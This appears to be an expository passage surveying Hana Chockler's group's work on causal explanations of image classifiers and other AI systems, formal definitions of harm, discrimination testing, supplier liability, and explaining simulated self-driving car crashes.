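One picture can have several sufficient explanations because classifiers, like people, can recognise a thing from different parts of it. The peacock has two, D alone and A with B. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) gives a good reason to look for more than one, which Sun and colleagues had doubted would add much insight. For a photograph that ResNet50 labels "tennis racket", two explanations include part of the racket. A third is a piece of the player's shorts, and the classifier is slightly more confident about the shorts. A tool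 that stopped at the first explanation could easily miss this error.

The program MultEX moves a circular search area over ReX's responsibility map and looks for separate peaks. With default settings, it found more than one non-overlapping explanation for 3,590 of 3,923 ImageNet pictures. When each explanation had to keep at least 90% of the original confidence, the number fell to 1,871, just under half of the pictures tested.

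### Masked pictures and independent pixels

Critics of masking object that classifiers learn from ordinary photographs, which look nothing like an image that is mostly one flat colour. The label a classifier gives such an image may therefore reveal little about how it classified the original. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake concede that virtually every altered image ReX creates lies outside the training distribution.

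The colour of the mask also matters. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) ran ReX on a photograph of an ibex with four different masking values. With each value, ReX found a set of pixels that the classifier labelled "ibex", but none of the four sets included any part of the animal. The paper also reports that no masking value was consistently best.

Their solution, activation-deactivation, leaves the picture unchanged and switches off parts of the network. An image network computes in layers, and each value in a layer depends on a particular region of the layer before. The method tracks which values come from the region to be hidden and sets them to zero before they can affect later layers. With nothing hidden, the altered network provably gives the same outputs as the original.

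The group tested this on three networks, using 150 pictures from each of three collections. They pasted each explanation onto 100 plain backgrounds and checked whether the network still gave the same label. They report that explanations found by deactivation were 30–40% more robust on average than those found by other methods, and carried over better from one network to another. The results were much weaker on backgrounds taken from real photographs, where even explanations that kept more than 90% of the original confidence preserved their label only about 20% of the time.

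This method answers the question of which colour to use, but only for convolutional networks whose internals are accessible. Even in those networks, some influence can leak through where a computation straddles the edge of the hidden region. The method can't be used on closed commercial models, the models that make black-box tools attractive, and the objection still applies to black-box ReX.

The objection that ReX's output is only approximately minimal is less serious. One query to the classifier is enough to check that a set of pixels is sufficient, but proving that no smaller part of the set is sufficient is intractable in general. Because ReX adds pixels in order of rank, an early one may turn out to be unnecessary. ReX could also miss important pixels surrounded by unimportant ones, though the group reports that this does not happen in practice. Either way, the set it returns is sufficient,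 because ReX has checked it with the classifier.

The assumption that pixels are causally independent is harder to judge, because features such as a cat's ear and eye tend to appear together. Chockler and colleagues answer that this is correlation, and that covering the ear in an image file does not change the pixels that show the eye. In the journal article they call independence an accurate description of images and "not just a convenient approximation". Chockler and Halpern were less sure. They thought pixels might well be causally connected and wrote that good explanations would need to take such connections into account. The argument about covering pixels is convincing for image files, and ReX is meant to explain only how a classifier responds to such changes. The argument would not support conclusions about causes in the scene or patient shown.

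### Scans, spectra and event logs

The method is harder to apply to medical images, because brain scans look much alike and a masking colour that suits holiday photographs may not suit them. An early study by the group, *MRxaI* (2023), compared explanation tools on 1,370 brain images with tumours. The classifier had missed the tumour in 118 of these, arguably the cases a doctor would most want explained. *MRxaI* excluded them, along with all healthy images, because an explanation for a negative result had no clear definition.

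Chockler and Halpern argued that Halpern's definition already covers explanations of outputs such as "no tumour". The explanation would be a set of pixels whose values rule out a tumour at all the likely sites, much as a radiologist points to the most suspicious region and says why it is harmless. If doctors know the smallest size a tumour can have, a net of healthy pixels with gaps smaller than that would be enough. Such an explanation is harder to compute, because ReX depends on ranking pixels and there is no obvious order in which to rank them when a tumour can appear anywhere in the brain.

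Raman spectroscopy shines a laser on a sample and records the scattered light as a curve, whose peaks can help to identify diseased tissue. In *SpecReX*, Blake and colleagues (2025) adapted ReX to find the parts of the curve responsible for a classification. They tested it on simulated spectra in which they had planted the difference between the classes, and SpecReX located that difference under a number of conditions. They call this a first step towards validation. Chockler and colleagues had warned in their work on multiple explanations that independence does not hold for spectral data and that assuming it "might lead to inaccurate results".

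Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, drop the assumption altogether. They study programs that predict the outcome of a process, such as a hospital stay, from a log of its events. In such a process, one event often causes the next. Suppose a patient's multi-organ failure leads to cardiac arrest and then death. Deleting the arrest from the log while keeping the organ failure might change the prediction, but the altered log would describe a history that could not have happened.

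Their tool, AC4PM, therefore lets each event depend on all earlier ones and does not mask any events. It compares the actual record with other plausible records from past data and from a simulator that has learned which events tend to follow which. When it finds a record with a different prediction, it looks for the earliest point after which the new prediction no longer varies in the data. The events that differ up to that point are a candidate cause, which AC4PM keeps if no smaller set also changes the prediction. Events in smaller causes get higher responsibility scores. The scores are estimates that depend on how well the simulator has learned the process.

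The group compared AC4PM with LIME and SHAP on 22 datasets from nine real event logs, explaining ten predictions in each and repeating every run ten times. With a neural network as the predictor, AC4PM gave the most stable explanations on 13 of the 22 datasets and shorter explanations than LIME on 21. On one dataset, it needed 4% of the events, while LIME needed 77%. But in its slowest case, AC4PM took nearly ten minutes per explanation, compared with half a minute for LIME. With a different type of predictor, LIME was slightly more stable.

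Yaacov and colleagues describe their explanations as consistently smaller than those of both rival methods, but their own figures for SHAP do not support this. With the neural network, SHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the 22 datasets and gave shorter explanations on four of the ten it completed. Three of the datasets record the treatment of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across both types of predictor, SHAP gave the shorter explanation in five of the six sepsis comparisons.

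## Harm, discrimination and liability

### Why "worse off than otherwise" is not enough

Knowing what caused an outcome does not establish whether anyone was harmed, and regulators need to know both. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and the Commission recorded that stakeholders wanted a definition. In Britain, the Law Commissions recommended holding the manufacturer, not the driver, legally responsible when a self-driving car crashes. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, argue that a formal definition is urgent because automated systems, unlike people, have no informal understanding of harm to guide them.

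The most widely held account in philosophy is that an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. This is Hume's test applied to wellbeing, and it fails in the same cases. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he is no worse off for the heart attack, and by this account it did not harm him. Under Halpern's definition, the heart attack is a cause of his death, as expected, because he lives if one removes it while holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him.

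The account also implies harm where there is none. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, yet hardly anyone would say that Batman harmed him. Bradley thought such problems so serious that he called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing the notion with others.

### A default and a better alternative

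Beckers and his co-authors add two things to a causal model. One is a utility for each outcome, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the person. The other is a default utility, the level below which an outcome can count as harm. An event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- H1: the utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
- H2: the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

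The harm is "strict" if a further condition holds:

- H3: the same alternative would not in reality have left the person worse off.

Under H1, Batman did not harm Robin by not giving him the golf clubs. Robin had no reason to expect them, so the default is the utility of not having them, and he has not fallen below it. If he were Batman's caddy and received a new set every season, the default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him. Under H2, a surgeon does not harm a patient by performing a successful operation that can give only temporary relief. The patient stays below the default of good health, but nothing the surgeon could have done would have produced a better outcome.

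The main worked example is a self-driving car that comes upon a stationary car eight seconds ahead. Its manufacturer assumes that drivers need ten seconds to take over, so the car does not alert its driver, Bob, and steers into the safety fence. Bob's injury has a utility of 0.5, compared with 0 for hitting the stationary car and 1 for no injury. The default utility is also 1.

H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. H2 also holds. If we hold fixed the fact that Bob's car did not hit the stationary car, and imagine that it had not steered into the fence either, Bob has a utility of 1, so the car harmed him. This scenario is as odd as the one in which Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses. Doing nothing would actually have led to the collision and a utility of 0, so H3 fails, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

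Bob replies that he would have swerved around the other car if his own car had alerted him. If "alert Bob" is added to the model as a third option, with a utility of 1 if he is right about his driving, the harm becomes strict. The definition does not determine whose model to use, but applying it shows that the two sides disagree about which options the car had.

### The rival account

Richens, Beard and Thompson had already proposed a definition of harm based on causal models in *Counterfactual harm* (2022). A member of Chockler's group heard Richens speak about it, and the talk prompted the group's own work. The definition in *Counterfactual harm* uses a default action instead of a default utility. The harm an action does is the utility the person loses compared with what the default action would have produced in the same circumstances.

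Both groups analyse the same medical example. Of 100 untreated patients, 50 die. Treatment 1 cures 60 and has no effect on the other 40, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 and kills 20. Twenty patients die under either treatment, but doctors prefer the first.

Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default action. Treatment 1 then harms nobody, since the patients who die would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10 patients, half of those who die, because they would have survived untreated.

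*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), which the group later expanded, compares each option with both of the others and takes being cured as the default. If patients' responses to the two treatments are independent, 16 of the 20 who die after treatment 1 would have survived treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 16. Treatment 2 harms all 20 of the patients it kills. Four of them would have died whatever the doctor did, but they count because the treatment killed them before the disease could, just as the heart attack killed Batman before the cannonball could. Without those four, the count would be 16 for both treatments, so on this analysis preemption is the only basis for the doctors' preference.

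Richens and colleagues object that this measures every action against the best one available for each patient, which a doctor usually cannot know in advance. Doctors normally measure a drug's harms against a placebo. If a drug works less well than its rival for some patients, doctors call it less beneficial for those patients, not harmful.

They also argue that the definition finds harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning in view of two enemy sharpshooters. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The soldier would also have died if the officer had attempted a rescue. But if one holds fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so by H2 the officer harmed the soldier. H3 does not rule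 this out, because the soldier dies in either case and H3 allows equally bad outcomes.

Chockler's group replies to the medical objection by criticising the use of no treatment as the default. With that default, they argue, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, and so does better than one that uses treatment 2. This is true if the hospital cares only about minimising harm, but Richens and colleagues subtract harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from expected utility. Under this rule, treatment 2 scores 0.8 minus 0.1 times the weight, and no treatment scores 0.5, so treatment 2 scores higher as long as the weight is below 3.

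The group also criticises the handling of a case in which a doctor follows clinical guidelines and sets off a rare allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, and that the right comparison here is with no treatment. Both accounts can thus usually reach the intuitive verdict with a suitable baseline. The drowning soldier is a more serious problem for Chockler's group, because the finding of harm there follows from their definition of cause, and arguments about the medical default do not resolve it.

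### How much harm, and who sets the default

To measure harm, Beckers and colleagues take the default utility or the utility of a better alternative, whichever is lower, and subtract the utility of the actual outcome. If several alternatives qualify, they use the one that gives the largest difference. Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is 20%, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so the default utility is 0.2. If Alice has only $5 in cash and no other way to tip, leaving $5 does no harm, and leaving $1 does a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, leaving $5 does a harm of 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, and leaving $20 or more does no harm.

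The choice of default can reverse a decision. Consider a patient who can stay on a medicine that keeps them stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that cures 99% of patients and kills 1%. If the default is full health, the expected harm is about 0.5 for the medicine and 0.005 for the operation. If the patient has grown used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and the operation still does 0.005. (The paper gives the operation's harm in the first case as the full probability of death, which skips the comparison with the medicine, but the ranking is the same.)

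Defaults matter even more when a policy affects several people. Beckers and colleagues discuss a hospital that could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by, Billy, for his organs. Adding up utilities favours killing him, but they argue that leaving him alone harms no one if the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health. This works only if the patients' default includes dying of their illnesses, because if their default were survival, sparing Billy would harm all five.

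Adding up expected harms can also hide who bears them. The researchers therefore propose penalizing any policy under which the average harm to an identifiable group exceeds the average for everyone by a set amount. Someone has to list the groups in advance and choose the penalty and the threshold.

The group also allows policymakers to weight probabilities as people do, such as by treating the one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash on a car journey as zero. With that weighting, driverless cars should travel at the speed limit, whereas under the ordinary calculation of expected harm they should travel at 80% of it. People's tendency to ignore a risk is weak evidence that a manufacturer should ignore it too, and the group leaves policymakers to decide how far to follow such habits.

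Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default and expect reasonable people to disagree. Suppose a hospital's AI system is more accurate than doctors overall but misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a human diagnosis would probably have achieved. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so only outcomes possible under that policy should count. Beckers and colleagues see this as a dispute about the default and think it an advantage that their definition makes the dispute explicit.

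Halpern defended the freedom to choose causal models in much the same way. But evidence about how the world works can help settle a dispute over a causal model, whereas a default is partly a judgement about what someone was entitled to expect. A legal definition would require a legislature or regulator to make that judgement in advance, or a court to make it afterwards.

### Testing for discrimination

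*On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) considers a regulator who must certify that a bank's AI system does not discriminate between loan applicants by attributes such as gender or ethnicity. The regulator must watch for proxies, variables that stand in for a sensitive attribute, but must permit decisions based on "allowed" variables such as salary, even if these correlate with a sensitive attribute. Chockler and Halpern proved that deciding whether a system is fair in their sense is co-NP-complete. The regulator can quickly confirm a violation once it is found, but no known method can quickly rule out violations in every case. They argue that the problem should still be manageable in practice. According to causaLens' *Certifying AI Fairness*, they also proved that certifying fairness towards any one applicant takes little computation. That would help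 with an individual complaint, though the regulator would still need a causal model that both sides accept.

### Dividing liability among suppliers

After a crash, a manufacturer may want to recover its costs from the companies that supplied the faulty parts. In *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems* (2026), Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi propose a formula that the parties could write into their contracts. Each part has a specification, which gives the correct output for every input. A set of parts is a cause of the failure if making them all meet their specifications would have prevented it, and correcting only some of them would not.

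Their example is an emergency braking system. Its control unit multiplies a speed reading by a radar reading, which rises as an obstacle gets closer, and adds a constant of 10. Both readings should be 10, which would give a braking force of 110. Instead, both sensors read 20 and the control unit adds 20 instead of 10, so the force is 420, above the 250 at which the system fails. Correcting either sensor alone brings the force down to 220, but correcting the control unit alone only brings it down to 410. Under the formula, the two sensor suppliers each bear half the liability, and the control unit's supplier bears none despite its error.

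When no single repair is enough, the formula measures how far repairing each part moves the system out of failure once the other parts in a cause are fixed. It then averages the results over every cause that includes that part. In another example, three parts have errors of 10, 10 and 8, and preventing the failure requires correcting any two of them. Their shares are about 35%, 35% and 30%.

Aryan and colleagues use Hume's test because it is fast, but they apply it to sets of parts, so two faults that mask each other can still form a cause together. They also prove that when a part is a cause by itself, its liability is proportional to the quantitative harm, with the default set at infinity so that it has no effect. The baseline is instead the specification, which the parties agreed on beforehand, so there is no argument over defaults. But if every part meets its specification and the system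 still fails, the formula assigns no liability to any supplier. The formula therefore depends on the quality of the specifications, and Chockler's thesis was about gaps in specifications. Aryan and colleagues leave faults in the manufacturer's design to future work.

They tested the formula on randomly generated systems of 5 to 14 parts and compared it with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a part's contribution over every possible group of other parts. When the formula considered causes of up to three parts, the two methods usually agreed. On a scale from 0 to 2, they differed by more than 0.4 in at most 7.3% of systems. The formula was also much faster on larger systems. These results support using it as a faster substitute for the Shapley value, but the tests did not include a real crash or contract.

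### Explaining simulated crashes

The crash research that King's College London publicised on 4 June 2026 is separate from the liability paper, and Chockler is the only author the two papers share. The announcement, *Driverless cars are on the rise* (King's College London, 2026), quotes the first author, Khen Elimelech, and describes algorithms that may explain why some self-driving cars crash. The study, *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026), used only simulated cars. It looks for causes among the obstacles on the track, whereas the liability paper looks for them among the car's parts.

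As in ReX, an explanation is a minimal sufficient set, but of obstacles instead of pixels. Elimelech and colleagues had to change the method to exclude obstacles that the car never observed, since these cannot have affected its steering. They also had to require the same type of crash, for example a collision with the same obstacle, because removing one obstacle may send the car into another.

They tested the method on 32 crashes of a car steered by a neural network. With 15 obstacles on the track, trying every combination took a median of 1,152 simulated runs and gave explanations of three obstacles. A search guided by degrees of responsibility found equally small explanations in 399 runs, including 200 sample runs used to estimate those degrees. A rougher version took only 109 runs but returned 9.5 obstacles, too many to narrow down the cause much. King's College London reported savings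 of "orders of magnitude", but this is true only of the rougher version, and only if one ignores the sample runs. With six obstacles, trying every combination took the fewest runs of any method.

The announcement also says that researchers had previously tried actual causality only on image classifiers. This leaves out the counterexample tool Chockler helped build at IBM.

Elimelech and colleagues look only for sufficient explanations. They acknowledge that necessary ones, from which an engineer could learn what could have prevented the crash, may be more suitable. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) covers both kinds. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) redefines the degree of responsibility to depend on the size of the changes needed to avoid the failure, as well as their number. An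 obstacle that needs to move only slightly can then have a higher degree of responsibility than one that needs to move a long way.

### Her statements on governance

Chockler made her clearest statement on governance in November 2020, about her part of the project on regulating autonomous systems. She told King's College London that she expected its main impact to be "introducing structural causal reasoning to the legal domain and policy making". She recommended a tool for regulators but did not say what the rules should be.

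In March 2024 she and four others organised a week-long seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, where Halpern presented the work on harm he had done with her. The five organisers signed the executive summary of the seminar's report, *Trustworthiness and Responsibility in AI* (Belle, Chockler and colleagues). They describe regulation as a process of dialogue and discovery as well as a set of rules imposed from outside. They want to help regulators and designers turn rules that are "necessarily vague" into a form machines can interpret, and they ask what is lost in doing so. The summary is broader than her 2020 statement, and it does not show which of the five contributed which idea.

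The report also contains an unsigned summary of a group discussion, with more specific proposals. These include licensing AI professionals who work on safety-critical systems, limiting the liability of developers who follow best practice, and deploying AI systems in high-stakes settings only when someone is willing to take responsibility for them. Chockler attended the seminar, but the report doesn't attribute these proposals to her. Neither her 2020 statement nor the signed summary takes a position on catastrophic risk from AI or on any particular AI law.
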